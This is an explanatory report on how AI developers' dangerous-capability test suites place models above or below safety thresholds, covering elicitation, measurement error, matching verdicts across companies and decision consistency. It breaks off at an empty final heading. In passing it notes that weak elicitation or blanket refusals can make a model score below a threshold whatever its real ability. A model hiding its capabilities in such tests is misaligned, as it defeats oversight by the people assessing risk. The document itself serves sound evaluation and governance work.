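# How consistently different dangerous capability tests place AI models above or below a threshold

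## Capability thresholds, test suites and verdicts

AI developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer needs to apply stronger safeguards before releasing a model, and sometimes before training it further. Developers usually describe these thresholds in words.

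METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

To decide whether a model fits a threshold's written description, a developer runs a test suite, which is the set of tasks, tools, prompts and scoring rules it uses to test for one dangerous capability. The suite produces a score. The cut score is the score that the developer takes to mean that the model has reached the threshold, and the verdict is the classification of the model as above or below the threshold. In practice, getting from the description to a verdict involves more steps, and people use judgement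 at most of them.

### One verdict from start to finish

In early 2026 OpenAI had to decide how dangerous GPT-5.3-Codex was. The model was made for writing software, and a model that does this well may also be good at attacking software. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the rules for the decision and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. OpenAI derives each threshold from a threat model, which describes how AI could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity a model is High if, roughly, it removes the bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale.

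Nobody can score a model against a sentence like that directly, so OpenAI relies on automated tests as proxies. A few months earlier, OpenAI had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The same suite included CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued software flaws, and a cyber range, which is a mock network to attack. An outside firm, Irregular, ran further tests.

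A model can fail a task it is able to do because the prompt is poor, a tool is missing, or its developer trained it to refuse. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). If the company plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), its testers should also train the model further, because attackers could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better method.

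Elicitation is easy to get wrong. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in the history of its safety policy that some tests from the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N (letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt) and asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared describe any intention to bring out a model's full capabilities.

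OpenAI sets soft cut scores in advance. It calls these "indicative thresholds", meaning levels of test performance that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. GPT-5 scored 27% on the capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI still placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, while calling it very capable in cybersecurity, so a high score on one part of the suite was evidently not enough for a High rating.

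The scores then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

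OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, its first launch to get that verdict. It said that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but that it could not rule this out and was taking a precautionary approach. The verdict therefore rested on a judgement about what the tests had not settled, rather than on a score that clearly passed the threshold.

The High verdict still led OpenAI to add safeguards. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and set up automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Under the framework, a High verdict in cybersecurity also calls for stronger protection against theft of the weights, and for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself if OpenAI uses it widely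 in-house. By contrast, a "below" verdict can end with a recommendation of no further action. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) applied the same High classification to the company's next general-purpose model in March.

### How three developers name their levels

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model, one that could create an unprecedented kind of threat, while it is still in development. The framework covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its decisions. The April 2025 version may not last much longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would develop the framework further, shortly before OpenAI's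 *Path to Astra* (2026) designated a model as Critical for the first time.

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", each of which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. This version also added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but less than severe. So far this tier exists for weapons and for the combined area of machine-learning research and misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend).

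Google's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's cut score is an "alert threshold", which can draw on expert assessments as well as test results. Google sets it to trigger when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A model that triggers the alert may still be well short of that level. If Google's experts find that it is, and that the risk remains acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. The same score could therefore lead OpenAI to conclude that a model may be High and lead Google to reassess the model soon, even if the two companies had identical tests and identical capability thresholds.

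Anthropic no longer builds its policy on a ladder of named levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in its version 3.4, in force since July:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to stand in for the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones
- AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences
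- the automation, or dramatic acceleration, of research in key fields, above all in AI itself

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cyberattacks, so there is no Anthropic threshold to compare with OpenAI's or Google's verdicts in that area. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In April it clarified that the research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current on December 2.

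For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry and cannot promise to do alone. It does not specify which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, because Anthropic says the field moves too fast to choose them in advance. Developers must instead make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic concedes that developers may therefore differ greatly on what counts as a good risk assessment.

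A verdict under this policy need not come from a test suite. In November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with Anthropic's other documents from the same week. In one of them, Anthropic placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the direction of the company's research, while the other document concerned a single model. Two developers could in principle check their verdicts against each other only when those verdicts concern single models.

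The law requires developers to have thresholds but lets them decide what those thresholds are. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Neither provision, as METR quotes it, specifies a test suite or a cut score. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy both sets of rules, and Anthropic also handles legal definitions of catastrophic risk outside its main policy.

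### Why the same model gets different scores

Even a developer that never changes its test suite will not get the same score every time. OpenAI warns that some of its published safety results are "subject to some variation". People who design school examinations and psychological tests have studied such variation for more than a century, and their basic concepts apply fairly easily to AI models.

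Suppose a model attempts a suite of 50 pass/fail tasks. It always solves 20 of them, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 20 about half the time. Its results can vary because language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at a task can take different routes. Over many runs, the model will average 20 + 10 = 30 tasks, or 60%. In a single run, the 20 uncertain tasks behave like 20 coin tosses, with a variance of 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2 tasks. A score of 28 one day and 32 the next would not be unusual.

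Now suppose that the developer replaces the 50 tasks with 50 others, drawn at random from a large pool with the same mix: 40% that the model always solves, 40% that it solves half the time and 20% that it never solves. The new set might happen to contain 23 of the easy tasks, or only 17. The variance of the model's chance of success across the pool is

(0.4 × 1²) + (0.4 × 0.5²) + (0.2 × 0²) − 0.6² = 0.14

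and over 50 tasks the luck of the draw adds a variance of 50 × 0.14 = 7. Together with the 5 from run to run, the total is 12.

A model's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of a test with equivalent tasks, which here is 30. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. Here it is the square root of 12, or about 3.5 tasks (7 percentage points), so the model will score between 27 and 33 about two times in three.

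Rerunning the same 50 tasks removes only part of this error. If the developer averages ten runs, the run-to-run variance falls from 5 to 0.5, but the variance from the choice of tasks stays at 7, so the standard error drops only to about 2.7. A developer that sees steady results when it reruns its own suite could easily overestimate how precise its measurement is.

Parallel forms are two versions of a test that measure the same thing with equal precision and give every model the same true score. Two random draws of 50 tasks from one pool come close to this. The difference between a model's scores on two such forms has a variance of 12 + 12 = 24, so its standard deviation is about 4.9 tasks. Our model might well score 28 on one form and 33 on the other. With a cut score of 31, it would be below the threshold on one form and above it on the other, although the model had not changed.

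Since nobody can repeat a test endlessly, examiners usually estimate the error from parallel forms. They give both forms to many people and calculate

standard error of measurement = *s* × √(1 − *r*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across all the people and *r* is the correlation between the two forms. If *s* is 8 tasks and *r* is 0.81, the standard error is again about 3.5. An examination board has thousands of candidates, though, and an AI developer may have a dozen models, many of them close relatives. An estimate of *r* from so few would be rough. Repeated runs and fresh draws of tasks, as in the example, are probably the more practical route for AI.

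The true score is an average under the conditions of one suite, including that suite's elicitation, and it does not measure how dangerous the model is. Suppose a better scaffold lets the model solve ten of its 20 uncertain tasks every time. Its true score on the original 50 tasks then rises from 30 to 35, which is more than the standard error, and no number of runs with the old scaffold would have revealed this increase.

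Two developers' test suites differ much more than parallel forms of a test do. Their tasks come from different pools, and their testers use different scaffolds. Each company chooses its own cut score, sometimes for a different purpose, and its own experts decide what the result means. If two developers tested the same model, any of these differences could produce a split verdict, with one developer placing the model above a threshold and the other placing it below the same threshold. The differences might also matter so little that the verdicts would nearly always match.

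## The argument that matching verdicts are enough

The most thorough way to prevent split verdicts would be to put every developer's suite on a common scale, a single measure on which regulators could compare results at every level of ability. Temperature scales allow this, since every Celsius reading has an exact Fahrenheit equivalent. Dangerous capabilities have no such scale, but regulators may not need one. The argument for doing without it has four premises:

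1. A developer has to add safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold, whatever its exact score.
2. Regulators therefore treat developers equally as long as the developers' suites give the same model the same verdict.
3. Two suites give the same verdicts if they correspond at one point, the cut score. A common scale requires them to correspond at every level.
4. It is easier to establish and check a correspondence at one point than at every level.

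If the premises hold, regulators can demand matching verdicts now, without waiting for anyone to build a common scale.

The argument does not seem to have a standard version or a well-known defender, though some writers come close to making it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common minimum threshold and would let companies set stricter ones. But they also want companies to use the same measurement procedure, which would be unnecessary if matching verdicts were enough. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, advises people who follow AI progress to track milestones or zones of capability instead of combining everything into one number.

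Company policies mostly fit the idea that what matters is whether a model crosses the threshold. The two levels in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* "map to specific operational commitments", and in a policy quoted by METR, Amazon promises safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the verdict that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, includes a sample report with a cut score of 60%. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and any higher score, whether 61% or 95%, leads to further testing.

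Professional licensing offers a precedent for this argument. Haertel (2004), in *The Behavior of Linking Items in Test Equating*, notes that fairness requires licensing bodies to hold the passing standard constant from one exam to the next. Colleges that admit students by their scores need more than a constant passing standard, because a given score has to mean the same thing every year. AI thresholds seem closer to licensing.

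### One matched point and a whole scale

Suppose two developers test the same models with different suites, and someone plots each model as a dot, with its score on one suite on the horizontal axis and its score on the other on the vertical. (Assume for now that the scores have no measurement error.) The two cut scores divide the plot into four sections. Models in the lower left are below the threshold on both suites, and models in the upper right are above it on both. Models in the other two sections have split verdicts.

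All the verdicts match if no dots lie in the upper left or lower right, whatever the order of the dots elsewhere. A common scale requires the dots to fall along a single rising curve, *b* = *f*(*a*), so that any score *a* on the first suite converts into a score *b* on the second. Even then, verdicts can differ unless the developers put their cuts at corresponding points. If the cut on the first suite is 45, the cut on the second must be *f*(45).

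Two thought experiments, with invented scores, show how far these conditions can come apart.

| Model | Suite A (cut 45) | Suite B (cut 60) | Suite C (cut 50) | Suite D (cut 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 20 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| W | 35 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| X | 50 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Y | 65 | 45 | 75 | 70 |
| Z | 80 | 70 | 90 | 65 |

Suites A and B rank the five models identically but give different verdicts on X and Y, because the developer of suite B set a much more demanding cutoff. Suites C and D order the three strongest models differently, with Z first on suite C and X first on suite D. Their rank correlation is only 0.6, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score around 0, yet all five verdicts match. This could happen if suite C tested finding software flaws and suite D tested long attacks on practice networks. The best model at one need not be the best at the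 other, and all three strong models could be well past the threshold.

A high correlation between two suites is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for matching verdicts. The disagreement between A and B is also easy to fix, because every verdict matches if the developer of suite B lowers its threshold from 60 to 25.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a similar proposal for "common limits" on AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity is better, and he expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

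Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the same log-perplexity limit would mean different things at different companies. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 720. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.72 and has not reached a limit of 0.70. If the other's splits it into 1,200, its model has a log-perplexity of 0.60 and is well past the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this would not be hard, and they are probably right. As with suites A and B, the developers need to move a threshold so that it marks the same ability on both measures.

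Exam designers have also tried matching two tests only at the pass mark. In *Equating a Pass-Fail Score*, Bechger, Koops and Partchev (2025) look for the pass mark on a new exam that best reproduces the pass-fail results of an old one. For each possible mark, they calculate the share of people who passed the old exam and also pass the new one, and the share who failed the old exam and also fail the new one. Raising the mark lowers the first share and raises the second. In one example, using answers to a psychological questionnaire, a mark of 14 or 15 out of 28 gave the best balance. The method does not require assuming that a point on one exam is worth a fixed amount on the other.

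### Safeguards for a model far above the threshold

A model far above a threshold may be much more dangerous than one that barely crosses it, and safeguards that contain the weaker model may fail on the stronger one. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and how much protection is sufficient must depend on the size of the risk.

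It also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. They then multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor for the conditions of release. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and less than 1 if access is restricted. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safety training.

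Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $10 million of damage with each success, for a total of $100 million. A model that raises their success rate to 3% would add $200 million of damage, and a stronger model that raises it to 6% would add $500 million. Suppose also that the added damage is multiplied by 0.1 if only vetted customers can use the model and by 3 if its developer publishes the weights. The stronger model would then add $50 million if limited to vetted customers, while the weaker model would add $600 million if its weights were published. The weaker model would be the more urgent problem, although both could be above the same threshold.

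A common scale of capability would not solve this problem, because it would not include the number of attackers or the terms of release. It might not even show how far above the threshold a model was. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI tests usually put models in roughly the right order but cannot show how far apart they are. For example, METR's time horizon is the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 reached 719. If these minutes were units of capability, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible.

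Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form. A verdict can show that a model needs safeguards, but to judge whether particular safeguards are strong enough, a regulator has to examine the model, how it is released and the safeguards themselves.

### Matching verdicts that are wrong

Two developers can agree that a model is safely below a threshold and both be mistaken. If neither knows about a scaffold that greatly improves the model's performance, both developers' tests will underestimate it in the same way. A regulator who rewards agreement could make such shared errors more likely by giving developers a reason to copy each other's methods. Regulators also often have no outside figure to check the verdicts against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a precise quantitative definition for only one capability threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy,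 the one for highly automated AI research, and the policy did not explain how the company would measure it.

Tests placed on a common scale, like tests with matching verdicts, can agree and still be wrong. A thermometer calibrated against a faulty one will give the same wrong readings. In either case, regulators need separate evidence of accuracy, such as results from stronger elicitation or studies of what people can do with the model's help. Matching verdicts still have some value without that evidence, because they stop a developer from gaining an advantage by choosing a lenient test suite.

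This reply works better for fairness than for safety. If a model is above the threshold and two suites disagree about it, the developer that received the correct verdict is treated unfairly. If both suites wrongly place the model below the threshold, the outcome is fair but more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to check again. A regulator who cares mainly about safety should welcome some split verdicts as a warning that at least one suite is wrong.

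The argument also applies only where developers test for the same threshold, because matching verdicts mean little otherwise. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, while the Google DeepMind threshold that Anterola and colleagues compare with it requires additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same capability could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Both verdicts would then be correct, and developers should not adjust the cut scores to make them match.

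### Several tiers

Many policies have more than one threshold for each kind of danger. Microsoft's has four levels, from low to critical, and METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 allows "multiple-tiered thresholds". For two test suites to agree on four levels, they must match at three cutoffs. Each further level adds another cutoff to match. With enough levels, the matched cutoffs would begin to trace the curve relating the two suites' scores, which a common scale requires.

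In practice, two test suites need to match at only a few thresholds, and matching even three is much easier than putting both suites on a common scale. At Microsoft, a model reaches the medium level for chemical and biological weapons if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It reaches the high level if it gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or gives someone with moderate skill meaningful help with a known one. Developers could match both thresholds without deciding how much more dangerous the high level is than the medium level.

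More tiers do make the matching harder. A dozen models spread over four levels would leave about three in each, and Bechger and colleagues have not yet extended their method beyond two classes. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* and found broad support for having different thresholds for different purposes, but no consensus on the number of tiers. But for cyberattacks, there is so far only one threshold to match between companies. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's High level roughly corresponds to Google DeepMind's only threshold in this area, and OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

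### Too few models near the cut

The perfect agreement between suites C and D is weak evidence that their cuts correspond. The developer of suite D could put its cut anywhere from 31 to 65, and all five verdicts would still match those of suite C. No model scored between 35 and 60 on suite C, so the comparison does not show which score on D corresponds to the cut on C. The next model might be better at finding software flaws than at long attacks and score 55 on C and 45 on D, in which case the suites would disagree. Developers need models that score near the cut to check whether the suites agree there.

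A scale can help developers find the cut on one suite that corresponds to the cut on another. If the relationship between the two suites follows a smooth curve, models far from the cut also help to locate the curve, and developers can read the corresponding cut from it even if no model lies there. Licensing boards often work this way. Lunz's *Test Equating For Comparable Passing Standards* describes putting successive exams on one benchmark scale so that the same passing standard can apply to all of them. Even Bechger and colleagues use a statistical model of ability to fill in missing results when nobody has taken both exams. Matching one point requires less than matching a whole scale, but building part of a scale may be the easiest way to find that point.

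Matching verdicts at one threshold requires only part of a common scale, which is much easier to build than a whole one. The hardest task in building a whole scale is linking tests of very different difficulty, for example to follow children's progress through school. Lewis calls this "nightmarish" because different methods can make the same children's progress appear to speed up or slow down. An index of general AI capability by the research group Epoch AI faces the same difficulty with far less data, about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Two developers who want to match one threshold can keep to tasks of similar difficulty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it, which is the range these developers would need to cover.

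Finding equivalent cut-scores would still require results from enough models. *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgment for linking cut-scores on two tests* used simulations to compare two ways of finding them. The first used the results of 90 test-takers and a set of linking questions, and the second used experts' estimates of how hard each question was. The first method was more accurate, but it lost its advantage when the linking questions were weaker or the test-takers came in clusters. According to the study, results from fewer than ten test-takers are typically about as informative about a question's difficulty as expert judgement.

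AI developers have few models, and those come in families. They could get more results near the threshold by saving versions of a model at different stages of training, or by giving one model fewer tools or attempts. But these versions would be closely related, and might all share a strength or weakness that an unrelated model lacked. For now, premise 4 holds for similar test suites with a fair number of varied models near the threshold. In other cases, developers would have to rely on expert judgement.

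### Trends, warning time and total risk

Besides deciding who needs safeguards, regulators want to know how fast models are approaching a threshold, and verdicts are a poor guide to this. Schools have the same problem when they report only the percentage of students who pass. *A Matter of Indifference*, from the American testing organisation NCIEA, explains that the change in this percentage depends on how many students are near the pass mark, so a small change in performance may move it more than a large one.

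Regulators who receive only verdicts could miss how quickly models are approaching a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If a model were 0.05 short of a limit, its successors would take more than two years to reach it at the old rate and about four months at the new one, but the regulator would receive the same verdict of "below" for that model in either case.

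But a regulator can follow a trend without a common scale. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers' figures need not be comparable with each other at first, because how the figures change within one family of models matters most. If each developer reported its own results on a fixed test, a regulator could see how quickly each was progressing and schedule assessments accordingly.

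The choice of measure still matters. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although almost three years of progress separate them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity.

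Thresholds for AI research are a harder case because some of them concern a rate of progress. Zinner describes Anthropic's threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. Showing that a pace has doubled requires a measure on which equal distances represent equal progress, and researchers disagree about whether existing measures are good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models. Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration in 2024 came from new tests that happened to suit those models. Two developers could agree on whether the pace had doubled even if "doubled" had no meaning on the measures they used. Other evidence could help, such as the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier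 labs* on how much of the company's research AI does and how the company divides its computing power.

Ten models just below a threshold might together add more harm than one model just above it, especially if their developers published the weights. Total risk can't be calculated by adding up either the models' verdicts or their scores on a common scale. It requires estimates of harm, in lives or dollars, for each model and each kind of attack. Anterola and colleagues offer only illustrative numbers for cyberattacks, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

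### Which decisions need only a verdict

The argument still holds when a decision has two possible outcomes, the developers test for the same threshold, and the regulator has separate evidence that the verdicts are accurate. The main regulatory decisions divide as follows.

| Decision | What the regulator needs |
|---|---|
| Does the duty to add safeguards apply to this model? | One verdict |
| Must the developer report that the model has crossed the threshold? | One verdict |
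| Would two developers face the same duty for the same model? | Matching verdicts |
| Which of several levels of safeguards applies? | A matched cut at each boundary |
| Has a developer reached a limit that applies to every company? | A cut that marks the same ability at each company |
| Are these safeguards strong enough for this release? | An estimate of harm, and tests of the safeguards |
| How soon should the next assessment take place? | The developer's own trend |
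| Has the pace of AI progress doubled? | A measure on which equal distances mean equal progress |
| How much danger do all models pose together? | Estimates of harm that the regulator can add up |

None of the first five decisions requires a common scale. That includes Pachocki's proposed limit, although he argues for a common measure. Developers could enforce a first limit with different measures if they matched those measures at that limit. Pachocki also hopes for later limits, and developers would have to match the measures again at each one.

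## Decision consistency and how it is estimated

A regulator who relies on matching verdicts needs to know how often they match. Examination boards have a similar problem, because a candidate who passes one version of a licensing exam might have failed another. They measure decision consistency, the probability that two testings give the same verdict. According to *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* (Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024), anyone who uses a test to classify people should estimate this probability under the main American standards for educational and psychological testing.

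### Two suites and 100 models

Suppose two suites test the same 100 models for the same dangerous capability, with these results:

| | Second suite: above | Second suite: below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite: above | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First suite: below | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The raw agreement is the share of models with matching verdicts, (5 + 85) / 100 = 0.90. Even if the two suites measured unrelated things, their verdicts would match 82% of the time by chance, because each suite places 10% of the models above the threshold. Both would place a given model above it with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would place it below with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

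Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement can also be calculated separately for "above" and "below" verdicts, which makes it easier to interpret. Each suite gave 10 "above" verdicts. Of these 20 verdicts, the other suite matched only 10, so agreement on "above" is 0.50. Agreement on "below" is 0.94, because 170 of the 180 "below" verdicts matched. If a developer's suite places a model above the threshold, there is a 50% chance that the other suite does too.

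Raw agreement makes tests look better than they are when few models are above the threshold, because the many easy "below" results outweigh the rest. A worthless suite that placed every model below would agree with the first suite on 90 models out of 100, as often as the second suite does. It would also satisfy a common guideline for exams, dating from 1988, that tests used for serious decisions should have a consistency above 0.85. Wolkowitz and Smith endorse this guideline with some reservations. When a dangerous capability is still rare, a suite could meet the guideline without ever detecting it.

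### Objections to kappa

Exam boards seldom use kappa, and Wolkowitz and Smith give an example of why. Of 100 candidates who take an exam twice, 90 pass both times, five fail both times and five get different results. Raw agreement is 95%, but chance agreement is about 86%, so kappa is only 0.64. They regard this as a paradox, since 0.64 seems low for a test that gives 95 of 100 people the same result twice.

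The low figure seems about right for AI thresholds. In this example, candidates received 15 "fail" results over the two attempts, and only ten were matched by a second fail, so agreement on "fail" is 0.67. A board that mostly wants to avoid failing competent people might not mind this, but a regulator cares most about the rare verdict because it triggers safeguards.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of models as well as on the tests. Suppose each of two suites has a 90% chance of giving any model the right verdict, and their errors are independent. The verdicts match if both are right or both are wrong, so raw agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for any mix of models. If half the models are really above the threshold, kappa is 0.64 and agreement on "above" is 0.82. If only a tenth are, kappa falls to 0.39 and agreement on "above" to 0.50, although each suite is still 90% accurate.

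Kappa depends partly on the share of models above the threshold. That share may rise from one year to the next, so kappas from different years' models cannot be compared directly. Developers could avoid much of this problem by publishing all four cells of the two-by-two table of test results, so that anyone could calculate whichever figure suits the decision.

### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

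Two suites can agree and both be wrong. Decision accuracy is the probability that an observed verdict matches the verdict the true score would give. Its table has the same shape, with the true score in place of the first suite:

| | Suite: above | Suite: below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score above the cut | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| True score below the cut | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

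The suite classifies 94 of the 100 models correctly, so its accuracy is 0.94. The three models in the lower left are false positives because the suite places them above the cut, but their true scores are below it. Their developers would add safeguards that the threshold did not require. The three in the upper right are false negatives, and their developers might release them without the safeguards required above the threshold.

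Researchers in educational testing usually report both error rates as shares of everyone tested, which makes each rate 3% here. Doctors more often ask what share of the real cases a test misses. The suite misses three of the ten models whose true scores are above the cut, or 30%. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who saw only the 3% could badly underestimate how often the suite misses a model that is above the cut.

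This second table would, on average, produce the first one. Suppose two parallel suites each have a 7 in 10 chance of detecting a model whose true score is above the cut, and a 3 in 90 chance of wrongly flagging a model whose true score is not. On average, 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 models from the first group and 90 × (3/90)² = 0.1 from the second would be placed above the cut by both suites, or five in total. The two suites would each be 94% accurate but agree on only 90% of the models.

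Accuracy is normally higher than consistency, because errors in only one verdict affect accuracy, while errors in either of two verdicts affect consistency. If a model has probability *p* of scoring above the cut, two independent rounds of testing agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.7, they agree 58% of the time, while a single verdict is right 70% of the time if the model's true score is above the cut.

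However, tests with the same consistency can differ in accuracy. If a test has a 90% chance of giving the right verdict on each model, its consistency is 0.82 and its accuracy is 0.90. If its verdicts are instead coin tosses for 36% of the models and always right for the rest, its consistency is still 0.82, but its accuracy falls to 0.82.

### Reliability, correlation and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the models tested, and it is estimated by the correlation between parallel forms. It does not depend on where the pass mark is set. Wolkowitz and Smith simulated an exam with a reliability of 0.898 and estimated its decision consistency at every possible pass mark. Using the same scores, they estimated a consistency of about 0.90 with the pass mark at 92 of 135 points, and about 0.86 with it at 100, the most common score.

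A longer test can be less consistent than a shorter one. *Estimating Classification Consistency for Complex Assessments* (Wan, Brennan and Lee, 2007) reports simulations in which a test with 25 right-or-wrong questions and two graded questions had a consistency of 0.847. Adding three more graded questions lowered consistency to 0.831. The pass mark was still half the available points, but it was now closer to the middle of the candidates' scores. Kappa, by contrast, always rose with test length.

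Scores on two suites can be perfectly correlated and the suites can still classify the same model differently, because their cut scores may correspond to different levels of ability, as they did for suites A and B.

Validity concerns whether a score supports the way people use it. Gonzalez, Georgeson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Classification Consistency of Screening Measures*, argue that consistent decisions are part of the case for using a psychological test, because with inconsistent decisions people receive services or diagnoses arbitrarily. But consistency alone does not establish validity, because a model that refuses every request about pathogens will be placed below the threshold every time, whatever it can do.

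### One testing instead of two

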